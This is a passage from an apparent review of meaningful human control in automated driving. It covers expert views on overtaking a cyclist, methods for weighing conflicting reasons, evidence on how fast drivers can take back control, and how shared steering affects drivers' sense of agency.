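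| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Strategic, tactical | Don't disrupt traffic through excessive caution |
| User and public acceptance | Strategic, tactical | Drive in a way that passengers find acceptable |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Normative, strategic, tactical | Follow local customs about giving way |
| Risk minimisation and safety | All four | Leave extra room when something blocks the view |
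| Human interaction management | Normative, strategic, tactical | Slow down to show pedestrians that they can cross |
| Comfort and user experience | Strategic, tactical | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Operational | Monitor the surroundings for the whole trip |
| Control transition | Operational | Give a clear and early takeover warning |
| Driver and system readiness | Operational | Don't rely on the driver staying alert |

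Safety is the only reason that appears at all four levels. A gap in the table means that no expert mentioned the reason at that level, though it might still apply there. The people behind the reasons also vary by level. Lawmakers and the public matter mostly at the normative level, other road users at the tactical level, and designers at every level.

### Overtaking a cyclist

The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, which drivers may not cross. The cyclist was travelling at half the car's speed, and the passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but according to the description, no safe passing zone was visible.

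Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including punctuality and comfort, and several of them thought the driver would overtake manually. This is a problem for the view that control need not lie with the driver. If the car has a steering wheel, the passenger may take over when the car follows the lawmaker's reasons and ignores the passenger's.

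Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. The only one who wanted it to stay behind the cyclist was also the only expert with a legal background. Several others favoured crossing the lines, because a car that follows closely can make a cyclist nervous and hold up traffic. Suryana and colleagues derived three principles from these answers. The car should always put safety first. If strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, provided it stays fully safe. It should still obey the law by default, with tightly limited exceptions.

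The interviews are better evidence of which reasons come up than of how to rank them. Interviewees were mainly asked what would happen, not what ought to happen, so the preference for overtaking does not show that they thought the car should overtake. The sample included no regulators, and nobody took part as an ordinary cyclist or passenger. The experts may also have been too confident that the empty lane was safe to use. If the car travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20, the car needs over five seconds and 60 metres of road to gain 30 metres on the cyclist. An oncoming car at 40 km/h would cover another 60 metres in that time, so the pass needs a clear view of at least 120 metres. Staying behind the cyclist for a whole kilometre would delay the passenger by a minute and a half.

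### When people's reasons conflict

Suryana and colleagues also gave the experts a simplified version of the case, with three people. The passenger wants to be on time, the cyclist wants room, and the road official wants everyone to stay in lane. Each of the car's three options satisfies two of them. Staying behind the cyclist fails the passenger, squeezing past within the lane fails the cyclist, and crossing the lines fails the official.

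If all three people count equally, the options tie. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) offers a method that scores possible paths against each person's reasons, with adjustable weights and a correction that discourages leaving anyone out. The choice then depends largely on the weights. In a simple illustration, the cyclist has a weight of 0.5, the official 0.3 and the passenger 0.2, and each option's score is the total weight of the people it satisfies. Staying behind scores 0.8 and crossing the lines scores 0.7. If the official and the passenger swap weights, the two scores are reversed.

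Mecacci and colleagues propose a ranking for a zebra crossing. Pedestrians and cyclists are at the bottom, followed by vehicle users, then designers, with the road authority at the top. The system acts on the reasons of the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of every group above it. Normally, this means cars stop for pedestrians. If a driver tries to keep going, the system takes control. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to block traffic, the people in the car decide what to do next, and may honk or steer carefully around them. They may not hit the pedestrian, because the authority's concern for safety still applies.

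The ranking gives sensible results here, but not all of them follow from how near or distant a reason is. Mecacci and colleagues admit that they put pedestrians before drivers as a moral choice. They would probably also object to some of what the 18 experts wanted. They warn that designers who program cars to routinely break traffic rules take over the job of elected lawmakers. Such a program could repeat in thousands of cars an offence that a human driver might have to justify to a judge, such as crossing a solid line.

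Defenders of meaningful human control reply that no theory of control can settle which values should take priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whose reasons are relevant. The reply is fair, and the theory does at least expose a choice that would otherwise stay hidden in software. But a driver learns very little from hearing that a car is "under meaningful human control" until someone has said which humans are meant.

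The tracing condition raises a further difficulty, because Mecacci and colleagues say that a system should never respond to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness to be good controllers. Taken literally, this would exclude a small child at the crossing. The sensible answer is that the car stops because lawmakers and everyone else want it to, so the child needs protection but not control. The same answer could apply to many adult pedestrians, who do not know how the approaching car works.

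### What remains of the driver's say

Nobody has a right to drive through an occupied crossing, so few people would mind losing control there. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagined a harder case, in which a tired man called John is on his way home when his car comes upon a crash. He knows he has a duty to help but wants to drive on. When he presses the accelerator, the car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. The car follows the law's demand over John's plan because the law's demand is the more distant of the two.

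They say they are not recommending such a car, and that a different rule could put individual freedom first. They also point out that people already give up detailed control willingly. A train passenger chooses the destination but not the speed, and hardly anyone considers this a loss of autonomy.

The comparison with trains does not show that drivers lose nothing. In the zebra-crossing design, Mecacci and colleagues count all users as in control as long as their reasons fit those of the groups above them, but not otherwise. But control matters most when a person disagrees with someone more powerful. A driver whose wishes count only when the road authority shares them has little actual control, even if the car is safe and someone is accountable for it.

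The word "reason" is ambiguous, which makes the problem worse. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve the ambiguity by distinguishing reasons that motivate people from reasons that justify an action. Suryana and colleagues adopt this distinction and count only reasons that justify. John's wish to go home may then not count if it doesn't justify leaving the victims. This makes the theory a better guide to good driving but moves it further from what the person in the car wants.

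Meaningful human control preserves human responsibility, and it can protect a passenger's travel plans if designers choose to include them. It does not give anyone the right to make tactical decisions. Drivers who value those decisions need a separate guarantee, such as a manual mode that the system overrides only to prevent serious harm.

### Whether the conditions can be measured

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined. Researchers have responded by trying to measure it, and have made more progress in measuring tracking than tracing.

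In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that interpret images and text respond to human reasons in the cyclist case. They first asked the models for a decision without giving any reasons in the instructions, then added reasons such as safety and fairness and checked whether the decision changed. They also varied the situation, including how soon an oncoming car would arrive, whether another vehicle was behind and how long the car had been waiting. This method is close to the test of what a system would do if things were different, and it does not rely on the models' explanations, which may be made up after the decision.

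Adding reasons moved the decisions significantly towards what experts recommended, but the researchers had first picked the model and prompting method that agreed best with the experts, which makes the result less impressive. Varying the situation was a stricter test, and there the decisions responded more strongly to some factors than to others. A model that follows reasons typed into its instructions may also fail to recognise the same reasons on the road.

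Mecacci and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that a car doesn't need human-level intelligence to respond to reasons, because a well-designed street can provide part of that response. A kerb between cars and cyclists gives cyclists the room they want without any software having to understand that wish. They concede that their zebra-crossing rule requires detecting when a person has stopped acting on shared values, and that this still needs research.

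Tracing is harder to measure, because it depends on what people understand and whether they accept responsibility. One approach is to compare drivers' answers to questions with their behaviour, as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) does for shared and traded control. For a robotaxi, the relevant people work for the company, so an inspector would have to find out who approved the software for a particular road, what they knew about its limits and whether they had the authority to refuse.

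## Whether drivers can take back control in time

Most drivers can act on the controls within a few seconds of a takeover request. They take longer to steer steadily again, and a few drivers don't respond at all. The task is harder at Level 2, where drivers may have to notice a failure without any warning. The power to take back control therefore adds little to a driver's agency if the driver can't use it in time.

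### The steps back to driving

Suppose a Level 3 system has been following a lorry for twenty minutes while the person in the driver's seat reads a newspaper. The lane markings disappear and the system issues a takeover request. The driver has to notice the signal, look up and put the paper down. The driver then faces tactical questions, such as how fast the lorry is going, whether a car is approaching in the next lane, and whether to brake, stay in lane or pull out. Finally, the driver has to do the operational work of steering and braking, after twenty minutes without feeling how the car responds.

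*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides taking back control into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. Researchers usually measure take-over time up to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that studies generally define this input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

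A short takeover time therefore shows that the driver has started to act, but the action may still be poor. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that a rapid input can lead to a poorly coordinated manoeuvre. In a doctoral thesis, Louw studied takeovers that call for a tactical response and takeovers that only require controlling the car. A driver may hold the lane within seconds and still not know whether the next lane is free, so being able to control the car does not always mean being ready to make a tactical decision.

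### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of why takeovers go wrong comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot automate. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

One reason drivers may struggle to take back control is that manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

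Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to act on. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but probably has neither.

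Bainbridge cited experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drivers may similarly be able to rest a hand on the steering wheel without paying attention to the road.

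The argument also applies to cars, with some changes. Owners of Level 2 and Level 3 cars still do part of the driving, so their skills should fade less than a plant operator's. But they may have only seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator may have minutes. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, note that a Level 3 driver must be able to drive as well as the driver of a manual car. They consider this expectation misplaced because drivers may come to need conscious thought for skills and rules they once applied automatically. They reasoned from published work and did not measure any drivers.

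Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Most participants in driving studies likewise learned to drive in ordinary cars, so the results may overestimate how well people who grow up with automation will take back control.

### Supervising a car that gives no warning

At Level 2, the driver has to notice the problem without help. According to Banks and colleagues, the car in the 2016 Tesla crash had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. An obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

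*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this remedy at Volvo with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the participants' car did not respond. Reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

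Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe the set-up in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. A driver in the back seat played the part of the automation, a method called Wizard of Oz, and the car never went faster than 70 km/h. Participants could first see the object from about 200 metres away, but the vehicle ahead then hid it until about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, before impact. At 70 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² takes about 24 metres, so a driver could take nearly two seconds to react and still stop. Drivers could also steer round the object.

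Thirty of these drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 did not. This requirement made no difference to how they responded, and some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. All the drivers had been told about the system's limits, and 60 had been trained in a classroom, but 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed.

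With 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers, and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them get hurt. But these limitations do not easily explain the main finding, that these drivers were looking at the object and still did not realise they had to act. An eye-tracking camera could not have detected this.

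Other work suggests that drivers respond late even when they realise they need to act. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first manoeuvre later at Level 2 than in manual driving and had less time left before a collision. Most of them acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually.

The car may not warn the driver when its lane-keeping system has low confidence. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined these systems in production cars and found 216 seconds per hour of driving when a system reported that it had detected the lane although its confidence was low. The driver was in control for 78% of that time, but for the remaining 48 seconds an hour the system was steering and gave no warning. Low confidence alone doesn't put a car out of its lane, but a driver supervising the system would want to know about it.

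Even when the driver gets a warning, it may be too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond their limits. On average, one car's warning to take over came 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Drivers of such cars have to supervise them without relying on a warning.

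### Level 2 takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the largest recent source on everyday takeovers. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

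In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, these drivers began to act before the automation switched off. But in 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, the shortest time to collision was lower in the following five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision was lowest on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

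The handover didn't necessarily cause the danger, since the gap also keeps shrinking briefly after the driver of an ordinary car starts to brake. A safety system should therefore not disengage as soon as the driver touches a pedal. The clips also leave out drivers who never noticed a problem and so never took over, and these cases matter most for supervision.

### Answering a takeover request

A Level 3 driver only has to respond to the car's signal, not detect the problem. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, some of them of Level 2 systems, with 4,556 participants in total. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average time to the driver's first input was 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

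Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as a film on a fixed screen | +0.29 s |
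| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

Motivation explains the odd result in the first row. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for the shortest takeover time. The fastest takeovers tend to happen in emergencies, and in some studies they came with severe braking or steering.

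Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulator runs by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing was urgent. The two engineers want designers to plan for the whole range. The averages in the 129 studies are too low because they leave out drivers who did not react at all.

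### Recovering steady steering

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after control returns to the driver. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, on a gently curving motorway at about 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver drove for a minute before the automation came back on.

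For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made many, and their position in the lane varied more. Their steering did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in plant operators, whose corrections make the process swing before it settles.

After the scheduled handovers, drivers steered unsteadily, but the car would normally have stayed inside a motorway lane. The standard deviation of its position in the lane averaged 27 centimetres over the minute. The figure was 51 centimetres when the driver had been looking away, but it varied so much between drivers that the difference was not statistically significant. The delay in regaining steady control would matter far more if the driver had to swerve in the first 40 seconds.

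### How far the car travels

UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver ten seconds to respond. In that time, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The table compares those ten seconds with the measured times.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Warning before the two tested cars left their lanes | 8 m | 18 m |
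| 2.72 s | Average time to first input | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 s | Usual minimum wait before a Level 3 car begins to stop | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest unhurried takeover in the Southampton simulator | 428 m | 928 m |
| 40 s | Return to steady steering in the Leeds simulator | 667 m | 1,444 m |

Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver to make a first input. At 130 km/h, someone who needs 2.72 seconds still has more than 260 metres to look around and choose a manoeuvre. The slowest Southampton driver would miss the ten-second deadline. If the car then braked at 4 m/s², it would stop after nine seconds, more than six seconds before that driver took over. A more urgent signal would probably have made the driver faster.

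The 40 seconds are not directly comparable with the ten, because the Leeds researchers measured from when the automation switched off, while the regulation's ten seconds start at the request to take over. A driver who uses the warning time to settle down may steer steadily sooner. Even so, a driver can meet the regulation's test for taking over and still travel several hundred metres before driving normally.

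### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably show correctly what makes drivers slower or faster, but are less reliable for exact times. The measured times could be too long, because people who know they can't get hurt may not hurry, or too short, because people in an experiment know that something is likely to happen.

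The rarity of real failures is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, for example, the automation failed in every automated trial, and participants had heard beforehand that it might cause a collision. Such an experiment can compare designs fairly, but it can't show how someone responds to the first failure in three years of commuting. The one-second gain between a first and a second takeover suggests how much a little practice helps.

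Experiments are also too small to measure the risk of a crash. If all 4,556 participants in the 129 studies had made one takeover each and all had succeeded, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,500 takeovers fail. At that limit, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each issued one request a day could have as many as six or seven failed takeovers daily. Confirming a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 takeovers without a failure.

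Only a large record from actual Level 3 cars could settle whether drivers can take back control in time, and the little research done on the road has mostly been about other questions. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) put 30 people who had never used Level 3 into a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot on a German motorway, but they studied acceptance, trust and ease of use. Such a record will take longer to build now that Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 from their new models.

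In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had sixteen people drive on a public highway in a Wizard-of-Oz car that offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. Some switched off Level 2 without meaning to, and some were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3. A driver could thus respond promptly to a takeover request and then wrongly believe that the car was still steering, an error that takeover times would not reveal. The sample is too small to show how common this confusion is, but cars that offer Level 3 usually offer Level 2 as well, so their drivers could face it too.

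### Longer warnings and gradual handovers

The simplest remedy is to warn drivers earlier. Experiments have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds of warning, but some of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found this too short. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Banks and colleagues cite an experiment that tested warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Driving after the 8-second warning did not differ significantly from manual driving.

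Earlier warnings help drivers only up to a point. Older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, but Liang and colleagues conclude that very early requests can make takeovers worse, because drivers become less alert or treat the request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies that recommended a warning time, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and had 6 seconds to spare, for a total of 8.65 seconds. The best-tested signs of a driver's readiness are physical, such as where the driver is looking. It is uncertain whether a car can predict the rare, very slow takeovers, which matter most.

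The system must also identify a problem early to give a long warning. At 130 km/h, a car covers 1.6 kilometres in 45 seconds. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but no sensor can detect that a load will later fall off a lorry. Longer warnings are therefore a good remedy for planned handovers, which were already the easier kind.

The car could also hand over control in stages, by continuing to help with the steering while the driver gets used to driving again. The regulation allows this, and the Leeds results suggest that drivers would benefit from help for longer than a few seconds. Abbink's steering guidance would be one way to provide it. But a driver who feels the car helping may think it is still in charge, so the car would have to make the division of work very clear.

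For Level 2, a more promising idea is to show drivers what the car is about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites a study in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. The projection addresses the mistake Victor's drivers made, because someone who sees the planned path run straight through a garbage bag has reason to doubt that the car will avoid it.

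### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring works well for some purposes. By the third time the automation switched off, about half the drivers in the Leeds simulator had learned to keep it on by looking at the road. Cameras can also detect a phone in the driver's hand, and Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. Watching a film on a fixed screen delays a takeover much less than using a handheld device.

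How the car uses this information matters just as much. The Leeds system returned control to drivers because they were looking away, which is when they were least ready for it. Their gaze then wandered for up to 40 seconds. A better system would get the driver's attention before returning control, and would slow or stop the car if that failed.

Driver monitoring can't solve the Level 2 problem by itself, because the drivers in Victor's study would have passed the monitoring checks. It is better suited to Level 3, where the car only needs to detect whether the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond. Even at Level 3, a camera can't detect whether the driver has understood the traffic.

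### A car that stops itself

Bainbridge advised plant designers to shut a process down automatically if stopping is simple and cheap. She wrote that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop, but stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous.

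A car that waits ten seconds for the driver to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 200 metres before stopping from 60 km/h, and about 520 metres from 130 km/h. If something blocks the road closer than that, the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. The ten seconds therefore help only with problems that the system can detect early enough or can handle until the driver responds.

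A car that could always reach a safe stop by itself would be Level 4, and would need its driver only to finish the journey. Level 3 cars come close to this in ordinary conditions, but may still depend on the driver after a severe failure.

This leaves the driver with the failures that people handle worst, because they are sudden, rare and impossible to practise in everyday driving. Drivers can reliably take over for exits, fading lane markings and roadworks that the car detects well in advance, but in most of those cases the car could also stop without them. Makers of Level 3 cars should therefore assume that the driver will not respond in an emergency and build the car to handle it alone, at least up to the speeds the system is sold for. Drivers could still choose to take the wheel when they are ready, which is a better form of control than having to take over within seconds.

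## Whether shared control preserves the sense of agency

Sharing control can preserve a driver's sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling what the car does, as long as the system does roughly what the driver intends. Help that visibly contradicts the driver weakens this sense. A driver who can take back control may still not feel in control, and the reverse also happens. The feeling is a poor guide to who is actually in control, because in some experiments it stayed just as strong when a computer did most of the work.

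### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When people act, the brain predicts what they are about to see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. The sense of agency arises when the two match and weakens when they differ. A driver who turns the wheel notices nothing special when the car turns as expected, but notices at once if it responds late.

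In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue that this model explains control of one's own body better than control of outside things such as cars. They cite an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions that announced those movements. The people who felt this control had sent no command to move, so they had no prediction from such a command to compare with the result.

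Success also affects the sense of agency. In a computer game with delayed controls, players felt more in control when the software ignored their mistaken key presses than when it carried out all of them. A later experiment found the same effect even when players knew about the help. Drivers' sense of agency may therefore depend more on whether the car does what they intended than on whether it follows every movement of their hands.

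### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. But people answer in hindsight, and their answers depend partly on what they know about the experiment. Participants who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. Asking during a manoeuvre would interrupt the driving, so ratings usually cover a whole trial and miss changes within it.

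Researchers can study the sense of agency without asking people about control by measuring intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was. If they do not move voluntarily, the gap does not seem shorter and may even seem longer. Someone who judges a gap of 500 milliseconds to be 450 shows 50 milliseconds of binding.

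Temporal binding is poorly suited to studying driving. It requires a distinct action and a distinct effect with a delay between them, but drivers steer continuously, and adding a delay would make the car harder to steer. People's time estimates also vary so much that researchers need many trials. Binding may not measure agency specifically, either. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research suggesting that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone acted intentionally.

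Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people with three measures: ratings, intentional binding, and how much quieter a tone seems to the person who triggered it. None of the three correlated significantly with the others. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect medium-sized correlations, so weaker ones could exist, but a result on one measure can't be used as a substitute for results on the others.

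One reason may be that people can judge that they caused something without having felt it at the time. In the second of two experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. Their time estimates showed binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Yet they mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction themselves. When the computer chose at random, they mostly said they had not, even if they won points.

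A driver who asks the car to overtake a lorry and lets it carry out the manoeuvre may sincerely judge that they overtook the lorry, without ever having felt that the manoeuvre was their own.

### Automating a flight task step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied automation using both ratings and time estimates. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft blocked the path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, dial it in with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A message then showed whether the conflict was over.

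In one condition the person did all three jobs. In the others, the computer chose the heading, or chose it and dialled it in, or did everything while the person watched. The message came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. With each job the computer took over, they judged the delay to be longer and said they had played a smaller part in avoiding the other aircraft. At the shortest delay, however, the estimates did not differ significantly between conditions.

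In three of the four conditions, the person pressed the same button and saw the same kind of message, so the loss of agency between those conditions must have come from the earlier steps of choosing and dialling. This fits a finding in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of human–computer interaction, that people feel more agency when they have more options.

Approving a lane change that the car suggests is like pressing the button after the computer has chosen the heading, so it may feel less like the driver's own act than requesting the lane change would. BMW's motorway system allows both, so it would be a good place to test this.

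Berberian and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the two measures, averaging −0.84. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each person contributed only four data points and both measures changed steadily as automation increased. The wait may also have felt longer to people who merely watched, because they had nothing to do.

### Help that the driver does not notice

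The first evidence from driving also suggested that help reduces the sense of agency. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe a 2018 simulator study by Yun and others in which the system corrected the steering only when the car strayed from the road. Drivers still rated their agency lower than in manual driving, probably because they could easily tell when the system intervened.

Some of the same researchers then tested assistance that matched what the driver was trying to do. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) put 19 young men in a simulator at about 60 km/h. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed to 46.8 km/h, or to 28.8 km/h in the riskier version. In half of the 40 trials, a system the drivers had not been told about began braking 100 milliseconds later, whether or not they touched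 the pedal.

Drivers rated their control over the car's speed above 5 out of 7 on average in every condition, with no significant difference between assisted and manual trials. They thought they drove better with assistance, and they kept a steadier speed after the emergency, but they were not significantly better at keeping a constant distance. The study was large enough to detect a fairly large drop in agency but could have missed a small one. Toyota's research institute funded the study and employed one of the researchers.

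In the less risky version, drivers felt as much in control when the system shared the braking as when they did all of it, even though the system could do about four-fifths of the slowing before a typical driver did anything. Drivers in pilot tests took about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake, which gave the system a head start of 600 milliseconds. At its braking rate of 4.98 m/s², the system would take nearly 11 km/h off the speed in that time, and this version required drivers to lose only 13 km/h.

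In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) measured how much of this help people can get and still feel in control. Sixty adults used a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar while software secretly removed part of their error. With 90% assistance, a person whose joystick input was 100 pixels off target saw the cursor only 10 pixels off.

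| Software's share of the correction | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| 100%, with the joystick disconnected | Lower |

Participants rated their performance higher with each of these levels of help than without it, and highest when the joystick had no effect. Their feeling of control fell only after they had lost nearly all their influence over the cursor. The 90% limit comes from this task and may not apply to cars. Participants also had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second, whereas a Level 2 driver may hardly steer at all.

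### A robot arm that takes the shorter path

Help can improve performance and still reduce the sense of agency if people can see that the machine isn't following them. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The system mixed each person's input with its own, as described earlier for steering, and its share, α, ranged from 0 to 1. At every setting the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, but at α = 1 the system alone chose the direction, straight towards the object.

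As the system's share of control (α) rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. Across all trials, longer paths went with higher agency ratings (r = 0.52). Because α affected both path length and agency, this correlation does not mean that efficient movement itself reduces the sense of agency. In some trials with a high α, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the person still rated their agency above neutral.

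The results probably differ from those of the joystick experiment because of what participants could see. Ueda's participants wanted the cursor in the middle of the bar and saw it stay close to the middle. Collier's participants pushed the joystick one way and saw the arm go another, and they had learned in training how the system worked. They could usually tell two levels of help apart when α differed by at least 0.2. A study of a remotely operated construction machine, cited by Wen, Kuroki and Asama, is consistent with this explanation. Operators kept their sense of agency when the system refined the path they were steering, but lost much of it when the system simply headed for the goal.

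People did not always want more agency. When Collier and colleagues let participants set α with a dial, participants chose nearly full automation in about 20% of trials and fully manual control in only 5%. In just over half the trials α stayed near 0.5, but the dial started there, so many people may have left it alone. These results may not apply to disabled people who would use such an arm every day. Collier and colleagues mention a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control of a robot, even though full automation took much less effort.

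### Shared and traded steering at Delft

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a study from Delft, is the most direct test of whether shared steering preserves the feeling of control. In it, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. Drivers could steer but did not control the pedals.

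Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated ones of about 100 seconds, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the system released the wheel as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres (Nm) of torque. It began to resume control after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

In every automated run, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers measured how drivers responded and reported most differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the results varied overall.

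| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 more |
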